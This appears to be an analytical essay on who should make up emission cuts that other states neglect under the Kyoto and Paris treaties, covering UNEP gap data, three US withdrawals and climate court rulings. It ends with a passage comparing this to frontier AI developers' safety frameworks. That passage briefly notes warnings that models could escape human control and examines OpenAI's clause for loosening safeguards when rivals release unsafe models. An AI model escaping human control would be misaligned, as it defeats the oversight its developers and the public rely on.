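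The Kyoto Protocol was stricter than the Paris Agreement. A developed state that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. A state that missed a cut therefore remained responsible for it, at least as long as the state stayed in the treaty and accepted a new limit.

### A shortfall that belongs to no one

Under the Paris Agreement, no particular state is obliged to make up a missing cut. A stocktake can show that the world is 50 units short, but not that A was responsible for those units, because the treaty does not set each state's share. Nor does anyone ask B or C to make the cuts instead. Unless some state volunteers, the people harmed by the extra warming bear the shortfall, though no government decided that they should.

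The same thing happens when a state leaves. After the United States withdrew, no other state raised its target to replace the American one. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which estimates the emissions gap every year, removed the American pledge from its calculations and used a projection of current American policies instead. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this made the world's policies look closer to its pledges, although there had been little real progress.

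UNEP estimated in 2025 that other countries would need to cut another 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to make up for the United States, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. This is a rare official figure for the shortfall left by one state. But it covers the rest of the world as a whole, so each government can regard the extra cuts as the responsibility of the others.

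A state can also keep its pledge while doing much less than its fair share. Suppose A pledges 5 units and cuts 6, while B pledges 30 and cuts 27. A has met its pledge and B has not, even though B cut far more. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on track to meet their NDCs have typically set targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. Meeting an NDC is therefore poor evidence that a state is complying in the philosophers' sense, and missing one is poor evidence that it is shirking more than others.

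### The gap in 2026

In October 2026 UNEP announced that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes the best path still available, on which warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. UNEP gives this path a 50 per cent chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the cuts this path requires with those states have pledged, all relative to 2025 emissions.

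| Year | If states carry out their pledges | To stay below 2°C | To return to 1.5°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–8% | 11% | 18% |
| 2035 | 11–15% | 24% | 45% |

Even if states also meet their conditional targets, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the path back to 1.5°C. These figures come from UNEP's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces. The larger gap is more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes that the world emitted in 2025.

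UNEP's previous report used a 1.5°C path that assumed deep cuts began in 2020. They did not, so UNEP now uses a path that starts from 2025 and allows more warming. The old path would have put the gap at 25 billion tonnes, 9 billion more than UNEP now reports, and nobody has cut those 9 billion tonnes. This resembles one of the responses to noncompliance that Caney lists, weakening the target, except that governments reached the weaker target by delay.

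The new path also leaves a large task to later generations. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, or roughly eight years of current emissions. UNEP doubts that this is possible. If it is, the people who do it will be taking up the slack of earlier emitters, many of whom will have died. The treaty does not divide this work among states either. Removal would also not quickly restore ice sheets that melt during the overshoot.

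Under current policies, UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100. It expects 2.6°C if states carry out their NDCs and then continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also reach their net-zero targets. In 2025 it had estimated 2.3–2.5°C for the NDCs, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). A co-author of the new report attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

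Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, which offset only a quarter of the 7.2 billion tonne increase from 124 other countries. Many of those 124 are poor and may have stayed within their fair shares.

### What is still conditional

The UN climate convention secretariat's own 2026 synthesis of the pledges covers the NDCs of 154 states, which produce 71 per cent of the world's emissions. If these states meet only their unconditional targets, emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). If they also meet their conditional targets, the cut will be 9 per cent. Keeping warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 per cent, and keeping it to 2°C requires 37 per cent.

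About a third of the promised cut is therefore still conditional, but the conditions have changed since Copenhagen. There, rich governments offered larger cuts if others made comparable efforts. In most NDCs, the condition is that other countries provide money or technology, and most of the states that set it are developing countries.

Shue's objection to conditional pledges applies to cuts that a state already owes. If C's fair share is 20 units and it offers 26 on condition that somebody pays for the last 6, it withholds nothing it owes. A rich state could use such offers to find cuts it can pay for. The conditional parts of states' pledges total somewhat less than 2 billion tonnes a year, which is close to UNEP's estimate of what others would have to cut to make up for the United States.

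### How outsiders work out the shares

Governments must explain in their NDCs why they consider their targets fair, but each may choose its own standard of fairness. Because the treaty doesn't set each country's fair share, researchers and campaigners calculate it themselves. The Climate Action Tracker, a project of two climate research institutes, collects the published methods for dividing emission cuts and calculates the range of targets they would give each country. Almost any government can find a principle that justifies a target at the easy end of its range. If they all did so, their combined cuts would be far too small, so the Tracker rates each target by the warming that would follow if every government chose a similar point in its own range.

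In *National post-2020 greenhouse gas targets and diversity-aware leadership* (2015), Malte Meinshausen and colleagues proposed a way for a willing state to deal with this problem. They thought it utopian to expect all states to agree on one principle for sharing the cuts, so they proposed that one large economy set an ambitious target and the others match it by whichever principle each considered fair. Of the two principles they used, one gradually brings all countries to equal emissions per person. The other gives everyone an equal claim to total emissions over a long period, so countries that have already emitted a lot must cut faster.

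Suppose these principles divide the 100 units as follows.

| Principle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly emissions per person in future | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Equal total emissions per person over time | 55 | 30 | 15 |

If A and C each choose the principle that is easier for them, A cuts 45 units, B cuts 30 and C cuts 15. The total is only 90, although every state can say that it has done its fair share. If B leads instead, and A and C match it while still using their easier principles, A cuts one and a half times as much as B and C cuts half as much. The total is then three times B's cut, so B must cut 33⅓ units to reach 100, with A cutting 50 and C cutting 16⅔.

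B therefore has to aim somewhat higher than either principle requires, to allow for the others' self-serving choices. But if A does not follow, the total is only 50 units, the same as when B and C do their original shares. The method deals with disagreement about fairness among states willing to act, not with noncompliance.

Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that the European Union, as leader, would have to cut its emissions to 67 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030 to give the world a likely chance of staying below 2°C. At the time, it had pledged a cut of at least 40 per cent. The gap of 27 percentage points comes to about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, since the Union's 28 members emitted some 5.7 billion tonnes in 1990. In 2020 the Union raised its target to at least 55 per cent, still 12 points short, although its membership and the accounting rules had changed by then.

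By this measure, the Union's first pledge was about three-fifths of what it should have been. Holz and colleagues, who aimed at 1.5°C and gave weight to income as well as past emissions, put the same pledge at less than a quarter of the Union's fair share. Both results show the Union falling short, so they justify criticism, but they differ too much for another state to work out exactly how many of the Union's missing tonnes it would be making up.

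### Paying for cuts abroad

Article 6 allows a state to pay for a cut in another country and count it towards its own NDC. Switzerland, for example, has paid for electric buses in Bangkok and counts the emissions they save. Thailand must add the same amount back to its emissions when it reports on its own target, so that only one country counts the cut. Negotiators call this a corresponding adjustment.

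A willing state cannot assume that paying for cuts in another state lowers world emissions. Suppose B has pledged 30 units and A has pledged 10, and both would meet their pledges exactly. B then pays for a project in A that is supposed to save 10 units. The table compares the results with what would have happened without B's payment.

| What happens | B's own cuts | A's cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
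| B counts the 10 units and A does not | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Both B and A count the 10 units | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| B counts the 10 units, but A would have made these cuts anyway | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Neither counts the 10 units | 0 | +10 | +10 |

When everything works as intended, B cuts 20 units at home and pays for 10 in A. This saves B money but only moves the cuts. The purchase adds to the total if B still cuts its full 30 units at home and A does not count the extra 10 towards its own pledge. In every case, the project must produce cuts that would not have happened without the payment. If the buses in Bangkok would have been electric anyway, the Swiss payment has no effect on Thailand's emissions but still allows Switzerland to emit more.

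Article 6.4 also sets up a UN-supervised market, whose rules require at least 2 per cent of the credits to be cancelled. If B pays for 100 credits there, it can count at most 98. This lowers global emissions slightly, but hardly enough to close the gap.

An extra purchase may only bring B up to its fair share. If B's fair share is 30 units but it has pledged only 20, it can buy another 10 from abroad without exceeding that share. Many rich states are probably in this position, since Holz and colleagues found that they could not meet their full shares at home.

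It also matters which state B buys cuts from. A can sell only cuts that go beyond its pledge, so it has a reason to pledge little. If A pledges 10 units and sells another 10, B is paying for cuts that A already owed. C has done its full 20, so paying it for further cuts doesn't reward shirking. B should therefore prefer to buy from C unless cuts in A are much cheaper or would prevent much more harm.

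### Putting pressure on governments through the reviews

Caney suggested in 2016 that campaigners should work with the treaty as it is. No system was available that would cut emissions effectively and divide the burden fairly, but Paris at least provided for regular reviews. Campaigners, churches, scientists and opposition parties could time their pressure to match these reviews. They could publish league tables showing how ambitious each government's target is and whether the government is meeting it. Caney mentions the Climate Action Tracker as an example of this kind of assessment. Parliaments could also debate progress before each stocktake.

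These league tables would make up for part of what the treaty lacks. A would be rated poorly for pledging only 5 units, even if it cut 6, and B would get credit for cutting 27, even though it had promised 30.

The new NDCs submitted after the first stocktake still add up to only a tenth of the cut needed for 1.5°C. Ninety per cent of the parties say that the stocktake informed their new NDCs, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), but a government can easily mention a review in its plan without changing its target. Publicity works only where voters or trading partners care about the rating. It has the least effect on governments that have rejected the treaty, which are often the ones whose missing cuts matter most.

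### Gardiner's case against Paris

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks the Paris Agreement has more fundamental problems than weak reviews. In his essay "We Never Had Paris", summarised by Bourban (2026) in *Climate Policy after Paris*, he calls the agreement a "dangerous illusion". His political criticism is that it kept the voluntary targets of earlier agreements and still has no sanctions. His moral criticism is that people alive now gain from emitting and can leave most of the harm to future generations, so they are tempted to accept an agreement that looks like progress but requires little of them. Gardiner calls this temptation moral corruption.

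Defenders of the Paris Agreement point out that the outlook has improved. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, credits the parties with "significant collective progress". It compares the warming of 4°C or more in some pre-treaty projections with the roughly 2.6°C now expected if states carry out their plans.

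In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner replies that the projections leave out possible reversals, since a government can abandon its current policies and expand fossil fuels. He adds that even without reversals, the projections show serious danger. In UNEP's 2025 report, current policies left a 10 per cent chance of warming above 3.3°C. He also thinks defenders should judge the treaty by its own temperature goal and not count any improvement as a success. He compares them to a sports coach who promised to win everything and, with the season almost lost, claims credit for beating a few weak teams.

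He also doubts that the treaty caused the improvement. Governments have often pledged what they already planned to do for other reasons. This is a serious problem for the draft decision, because comparing projections from before and after 2015 cannot separate the effect of Paris from that of cheaper solar panels. But for the same reason, Gardiner cannot show that Paris achieved nothing, since some governments might have set no target without the treaty.

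Gardiner's comparison with the original aim shows that Paris has failed by its own standard, but a willing state also has to ask whether it could achieve more in some other way. If B left the treaty because it was inadequate, A would not cut its emissions any further, and C might lose some of the support that other parties offer through it. B would do better to conclude that meeting its NDC does not prove it has done its part.

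### Replacing the treaty or working around it

Bourban agrees with Gardiner's diagnosis and considers three remedies, one of which is to reform Paris from within. He used to support this, and in 2017 he began developing a proposal to assess every NDC with an equity calculator so that states could compare their efforts by a common standard. Robyn Eckersley had suggested a smaller Climate Council that would represent the most responsible, most capable and most vulnerable countries and recommend targets to the rest. Bourban no longer thinks such reforms are enough, because the first round of new NDCs showed that the five-year cycle was not increasing effort as expected.

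Gardiner would prefer to replace the system and has proposed a global constitutional convention to protect future generations. Bourban sees many advantages in this but thinks it would probably take too long. He gives priority to a third remedy, complementing the treaty with action by national governments and cities. A national government can end fossil fuel subsidies, put a price on emissions, spend the proceeds on renewable energy and protect poor households from higher bills without waiting for a better treaty. Cities control much of their own transport, buildings and waste, and in many countries they already do more than the national government.

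This is good advice for B, which can act at home immediately. It could also get some of A's cuts made while A's national government refuses to act. If A's cities cut 10 units, people in A are doing part of A's own share, and B has 10 fewer units to make up. However, under a national cap on emissions, a city's cuts may only free permits for others to use. Cities can also shirk as states can, and no treaty assigns them shares either. Bourban's remedy is faster than Gardiner's mainly because it does not try to bind the unwilling.

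### Whether an institution may bind the unwilling

Stilz thinks that binding institutions will probably be necessary in the long run, and asks what would make them legitimate. In her sense, a legitimate institution may make rules and impose significant costs on those who break them, and others have a duty not to obstruct it. She argues that a climate authority would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

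- Its rules are necessary for a form of cooperation that morality requires, in which individuals and peoples can all govern themselves.
- The rules meet minimal standards of justice.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has authorised it.
- Its powers are limited, so that each people can still arrange its institutions according to its own priorities.

Such an authority could assign A its 50 units and penalise it for cutting nothing, which no body can do under Paris. A could still choose between wind farms, nuclear power and a carbon tax. Because the rules would need a qualified majority but not unanimity, A could not veto them and B could not appoint itself as the enforcer.

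A would object that this violates its right to govern itself. Stilz replies that peoples have this right for the same reason that individuals have a right to run their own lives, and that both rights have limits. If you try to stab someone and he holds your arm, you cannot complain that he is forcing his will on you. Likewise, a state's right to govern itself does not include a right to undermine the conditions other peoples need to govern themselves. Large emitters are already undermining those conditions for low-lying countries that may lose their territory to the sea.

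The argument is strong against A's claim to decide for itself whether to make its cuts, but it is less clear that the authority could require B to go beyond its 30 units. An authority strong enough to make A comply would rarely need to ask more of B. If it could compel B but not A, it would be forcing the one rich state that had complied to make the cuts that the other had neglected. Minimal justice might allow this when the victims' basic rights were at stake, but the authority would have good reason to record the extra units as A's debt.

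Stilz does not claim that governments could set up such an authority now, and she accepts that trying too early might backfire. She also does not dispute that smaller clubs of states, with flexible targets and rewards for members, may be the best way to start. A club can exclude A from those rewards without having authority over it, so B and other willing states could form one before a majority of the world's peoples had agreed on anything.

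## 2001 to 2026: what governments and courts did when other states fell short

The United States has rejected or left an international climate agreement three times since 2001. It was the world's largest emitter the first time and is now the second largest, so each decision left the other states with a gap like the one A leaves in the example. Their responses differed across funding, targets and actual cuts.

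### 2001: saving the Kyoto Protocol by weakening it

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. The treaty could not take effect until 55 states had ratified it, including developed states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced more than a third of those emissions. Without the United States, Russia could block the treaty alone, and Japan could block it together with either Canada or Australia.

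Governments met in Bonn that July to settle the treaty's rules. According to The Independent's *Bonn*, the treaty's supporters wanted so badly to avoid failure that they had very little bargaining power. The proposed deal included three large concessions by the European Union, one of which let Canada, Japan and Russia count the carbon absorbed by sinks such as forests towards their targets. C2ES's *Beyond Bonn*, a commentary from an American climate policy institute, explains that after ten years of negotiation the treaty's supporters had come to think a flawed agreement was better than none.

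RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, estimated that these events reduced the treaty's expected emission cuts from 755 million tonnes of carbon to 130 million. The American exit caused most of the loss, but the other developed states also weakened their own commitments. Den Elzen and De Moor calculated in *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement* that the decisions on sinks would leave those states' emissions about 0.5 per cent below their base-year level, instead of more than 4 per cent.

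The American exit also made it easier for other states to comply without cutting emissions. The United States would have been a major buyer of the emission permits that states could trade under Kyoto, so without it the price was likely to be low. Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses of permits because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up. A government that bought these permits could emit more even though nobody had cut emissions to free them up. Den Elzen and De Moor therefore thought it vital that Russia and Ukraine save their surplus for later.

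At Bonn, the European Union, Canada and a few other willing states offered developing countries more money, promising $410 million a year by 2005. Their treaty took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it, and RIVM considered the concessions on carbon sinks acceptable for the sake of an agreement. But no state cut its emissions further to make up for the American shortfall or the concessions, so the people harmed by warming bore the effects of both.

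### 2017 to 2021: stable pledges and some replacement money

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The treaty's waiting periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, and the next president brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle. The United States was formally outside the treaty for 107 days, but its government had stopped supporting the treaty long before the exit.

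This time, the other states did not loosen the rules after the United States withdrew. Kato and Itakura, in *Analysis on Indirect Influences of the U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, note that the other major emitters kept their commitments. One likely reason is that the Paris Agreement was already in force and let each state choose its own target, so no remaining state could demand concessions by threatening to block it.

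Some targets even became stricter. In September 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and in December the European Union raised its target for 2030 from 40 to 55 per cent below the 1990 level. However, the Paris timetable called for new or updated pledges in 2020, and the Union needed a stricter target to reach its own goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Neither decision is therefore good evidence that a government was making up for cuts that other states had neglected.

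There is better evidence that other donors replaced American money. President Obama promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. He paid $1 billion, and Trump paid none of the rest. Countries had promised about $10.3 billion in the fund's first round, including the American $3 billion. In the next round, in October 2019, 27 countries promised $9.8 billion without the United States. Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom doubled their earlier contributions.

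Pledges from the rest of the world thus rose by about $2.5 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion the United States had left unpaid. Some of these governments would probably have given more anyway as the fund grew. The fund also waited years for the extra money and received nothing from the United States for the second round.

The UN climate secretariat, which organises the negotiations, lost a much smaller sum. The foundation of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg offered it up to $15 million in 2017 and promised $4.5 million for 2018 to make up for the missing government contribution.

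### 2025 and 2026: a wider withdrawal

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2025 as the date of the withdrawal and 27 January 2026 as the date it takes effect.

Trump then went further than in his first term. The World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 he ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 framework convention on which the Paris Agreement rests. The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Experts quoted in Dennehy's *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps* (2026) considered leaving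 the convention more serious than leaving the Paris Agreement, because the United States would lose its place in the negotiations altogether.

In early 2025 the American government also cancelled $4 billion that it had promised to the Green Climate Fund but not yet paid. In January 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced that the country was leaving the fund and giving up its board seat immediately.

A state that stops contributing may also try to reduce what others provide. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder. *World Bank scraps climate financing after facing pressure from Trump* (Patteson, 2026) reported in June that the bank's climate financing was about to lapse under pressure from the Trump administration. If A uses its influence this way, B has to defend its own contribution as well as replace A's.

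Private donors again covered the smallest gap. Within days of Trump's order, Bloomberg's foundation said it and other American funders would pay the US share of the climate secretariat's budget. In June 2025 governments agreed to raise that budget by 10 per cent, to €81.5 million for the following two years. China's share rose from 15 to 20 per cent because its economy had grown, not because the United States had left.

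Large donors were less generous than in 2019. The United Kingdom doubled its contribution to the Green Climate Fund that year, but in February 2025 it announced that it would cut its total aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) describes the rest of the world as still scrambling in November 2026 to fill the vacuum left by the United States.

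The new emission targets did not fill the gap either. In September 2025 China announced its first target for an absolute cut, a modest one of 7–10 per cent below peak emissions by 2035. In November the European Union set a range of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent below the 1990 level for the same year. The lower figure lies on a straight line from the Union's existing 2030 target to zero net emissions in 2050, so it adds nothing to the Union's earlier promises. The higher figure is on the path to a 90 per cent cut by 2040, but EU governments agreed that foreign carbon credits could supply up to 5 percentage points of that cut.

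At the 2025 conference in Brazil, 194 countries reaffirmed their commitment to the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. A group of 24 American state governors also said they would keep to the country's Paris goals. If they succeed, other countries will have a smaller shortfall to make up.

### Why money is easier to replace than cuts

After all three exits, others replaced or added some money, but no government promised to make the cuts the United States had abandoned. One reason is that the cuts would cost far more. The American share of the climate secretariat's budget is about 22 per cent, or roughly €9 million a year, which one rich person can pay. At $50 a tonne, the 2 billion tonnes of extra cuts in UNEP's estimate would cost $100 billion a year, about ten thousand times as much.

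It is also clearer who should do what when an organisation lacks money. The secretariat knows how much is missing, and a donor who pays that amount solves the problem. By contrast, nobody has divided the 2 billion tonnes among the remaining states. The Green Climate Fund lies between these two cases. Its donors raised their contributions in 2019 at a pledging meeting where each could see what the others gave.

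Hoel's model also implies that a government cuts more when another country cuts less. At the earlier example's rate of 0.2 units for each unit, A's failure to cut 50 units would lead another country to cut 10 more. There is little sign that governments responded this way to the American exits, and after 2001 they did the opposite.

This is bad for the victims of warming, but it also weakens the argument that B should not make extra cuts because other states would then do less. The formula behind that argument also predicts that other states will do more when A does less. If governments hardly respond to a large emitter's exit, they may hardly respond to B's extra cuts either. Three exits are not enough evidence to decide this, since technology, wars and elections also affected what governments did.

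### What it would cost others to make the American cuts

Dai, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of the US withdrawal from Paris Agreement*, estimated the extra cost to China and India if they had to absorb part of the American shortfall. They used an economic model in which prices and production adjust to limits on emissions. They held the world's cumulative emissions constant, so any extra emissions by the United States left less for everyone else. The table gives their results for a 2°C goal, with ranges that depend on how far the United States falls short.

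| Country | Additional loss of national income | Additional loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| China | $23.3–72.6 billion | $17.4–54.2 |
| India | $14.2–43.1 billion | $9.3–28.2 |

These losses seem bearable for China. India's loss per person is about half of China's, but its average income is only about a fifth of China's, so the burden on its people is much heavier. Asking India to make extra cuts is like asking C to make some of A's cuts, which Caney's principles would rule out as long as richer states could make them. The European Union and Japan are more plausible candidates, and an earlier article, *The Impacts of U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (Dai, Zhang and Wang, 2017), studied them together with China.

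Kato and Itakura report a different result from an earlier model, in which the American exit hardly changed the cost per tonne of the other major emitters' cuts. The two findings may well be compatible, because an American exit need not cost other states much if they only keep their existing pledges. Dai and colleagues calculated the cost of keeping the world's total emissions unchanged, which nobody has pledged to do.

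If nobody makes up the shortfall, the world warms more. *The global impacts of US climate policy* compares three paths for global emissions with versions in which American climate efforts after 2015 pause for a time or stop completely. In those versions, the world is 0.081 to 0.161°C warmer by 2100. Even the lower figure is large for one country's inaction, and the warming would harm many people much poorer than those who could have prevented it.

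### A group project with one idle member

Soon after Trump's order, Burkett (2025) asked in *The Paris Agreement and Taking Up the Slack* whether other countries had to cut their emissions further. He compares the situation to a project for which five students will share one grade. On the evening before the deadline, four have finished their parts and the fifth has done nothing. It is unfair if the four have to do his work, especially since he will get the same grade. But if they refuse, all five will fail. Burkett concludes that they have a self-interested reason to do the extra work, even if fairness does not require it.

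Self-interest is a weaker reason for states than for the students. The four students will get all the benefit of their extra work the next day, but most of the benefit of an extra emission cut goes to other countries and later generations. If B's government considered only B's interest, it would usually stop cutting long before it reached its limit. A duty to make large extra cuts must therefore be based mainly on what B owes the victims.

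Burkett also distinguishes "lateral" slack-taking, in which other countries do more, from "vertical" slack-taking, in which residents of the country that falls short do what their government will not. The United States had pledged to halve its emissions from their 2005 level by 2030. Burkett calculates that its residents emitted 20.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide each in 2005 and now emit 14.3, so each would have to cut another 3.95 tonnes to reach half the 2005 figure. Giving up a car saves 2.4 tonnes on average and skipping a transatlantic flight saves 1.6, so doing both would be enough.

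This makes the task look easier than it is. The American population was about 296 million in 2005 and may reach about 345 million by 2030. Halving national emissions would then leave each resident about 8.9 tonnes, so each would have to cut 5.4 tonnes, not 3.95. Most Americans also do not fly across the Atlantic in a given year, so they cannot cut emissions by skipping that flight. They depend on power stations, roads and buildings that they cannot change alone. State governments can change some of these, so vertical slack-taking has a better chance if the governors do much of it.

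### The Dutch Supreme Court on other countries' failures

Governments have not volunteered to make the cuts that others neglect, and courts have not ordered them to. But courts have rejected the argument that a state may do less than its own part because others do too little.

The environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch government, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The order rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people's lives, homes and families. The government had argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's and that it could not solve the problem alone.

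The Supreme Court did not accept a country's small share of emissions or other countries' failures as an excuse. If it had, any country could have escaped its responsibility by pointing to the others. The judges thought that all countries were most likely to contribute if none of them could use this defence. They added that every cut helps, because it leaves more of the carbon budget unused.

The same reasoning limits what a court can demand. The judges compared climate change to a river that several states pollute, where each state is responsible for what it discharged. They concluded that the Netherlands had to do "its part". On this view, B is responsible for its own 30 units whatever A does, but not for A's 50.

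The courts were also cautious about the size of the Dutch share. They started from the IPCC's finding that developed countries as a group should cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The trial court ordered only a 25 per cent cut because it thought the government should decide whether to go higher. Yet the government had not claimed that a larger cut would be an undue burden, and its own target had been 30 per cent until 2011. Since the Netherlands is one of the richest developed countries, its fair share was probably well above the minimum.

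The government also raised two practical objections: industry might move abroad, and other European countries could use any emission permits the Netherlands left unused. The appeal court replied that the government had not shown that industry would move, and that nobody could simply assume that other European countries would do less. The reply about permits is not fully convincing, because under a fixed cap foreign companies can use spare permits whatever their own governments do. (In 2018 the European Union agreed to start cancelling some surplus permits, which reduces this problem.)

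Dutch emissions in 2020 were about a quarter below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. The ruling may have brought the Netherlands closer to making its own share of the cuts, but it did not require the country to make up for other states' shortfalls.

### The European and international courts

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little to protect them from climate change. The court agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It also held that each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot evade it by pointing to that of other states.

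The judges criticised Switzerland for not working out how much it could still emit in total before reaching net zero. They gave states wide freedom to choose their policies but much less over how far emissions must fall. They did not set a target, and left Switzerland to decide on specific measures under the supervision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling requires. Some think a state only has to set a carbon budget and keep to it, and can still decide what its fair share is. Others think the budget must be a fair share of what the world can emit while staying within 1.5°C. If the second group is right, some European states will soon have used up their shares, and may have to cut emissions at home as fast as they can and support further cuts abroad. These states would be dealing with the results of their own emissions, though they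 might look as if they were taking up the slack for others.

The International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it is an authoritative statement of their legal duties. The court held that states have a duty to prevent climate harm even though many of them cause it together. A state whose wrongful conduct contributed to damage can still owe compensation if the damage had other causes. Victims can bring a claim against one state without suing the others, and a court may then hold each state responsible for part of the damage.

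The opinion comes closest to requiring states to do more than their fair share where it discusses climate pledges. The court says that all the pledges "taken together" must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If A pledges nothing, the pledges can meet this standard only if B and C pledge more than their fair shares. But the court also says that each state must make an "adequate contribution", which suggests that A is the one in breach, and it doesn't say that the others must make A's cuts.

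The court also says that each state must "do its utmost" to make its pledge as ambitious as possible. If B could cut 55 units, it might have to pledge 55, even if every other state did its fair share. However, the standard depends on a state's past emissions, level of development and circumstances, and the court calls for a fair division of the burden. A judge could therefore decide that 30 units were enough. The opinion gives campaigners a reasonable argument for demanding more from rich states, but it does not settle how much more.

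It is clearer about states that leave the treaties. The duty to prevent serious environmental harm also exists in customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a climate agreement. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way must show that its policies meet this duty. Leaving the Paris Agreement and the framework convention therefore does not free the United States from responsibility for its emissions.

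The court adds that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. B could therefore object to A's conduct even if the warming mostly harmed people in C. B may struggle to find a court that can hear the case, since the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. B can still use the opinion in negotiations and to defend trade measures that press A to make cuts.

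## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers say they will do when rivals neglect safety

The Dutch government argued in court that it could not solve climate change alone, and the judges rejected this as a reason to do less. AI developers face a similar question when a rival is less careful. They mostly answer it themselves, in policies they write and can change.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both warn that such models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, or could escape human control. Each has therefore published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model has them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework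 (Beta)* (2023). The precautions require time and computing power, so a developer that takes them may fall behind one that does not.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with a High capability makes a known kind of severe harm much easier, for instance by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must not deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model with a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. It might, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, and must halt development until it has specified them.

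Under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a capability if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this last claim.

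Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 40. OpenAI remains more protective than the rival as long as it blocks more than 40. The condition about overall risk is usually stricter. If anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the rival, weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little risk. If the rival's model is expensive or hard to obtain, weaker safeguards add more risk, and OpenAI has to block more requests. If every careful developer had the same clause, one careless rival could lead them all to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

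Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from, among others, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The critics focused on a sentence saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the conditions in the next sentence, so the clause is less permissive than the quotation suggests. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because its internal Safety Advisory Group, when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

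The clause was probably still in force in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September, when it placed a model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The rewrite could still remove the clause or change its conditions.

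### Anthropic's promise to pause

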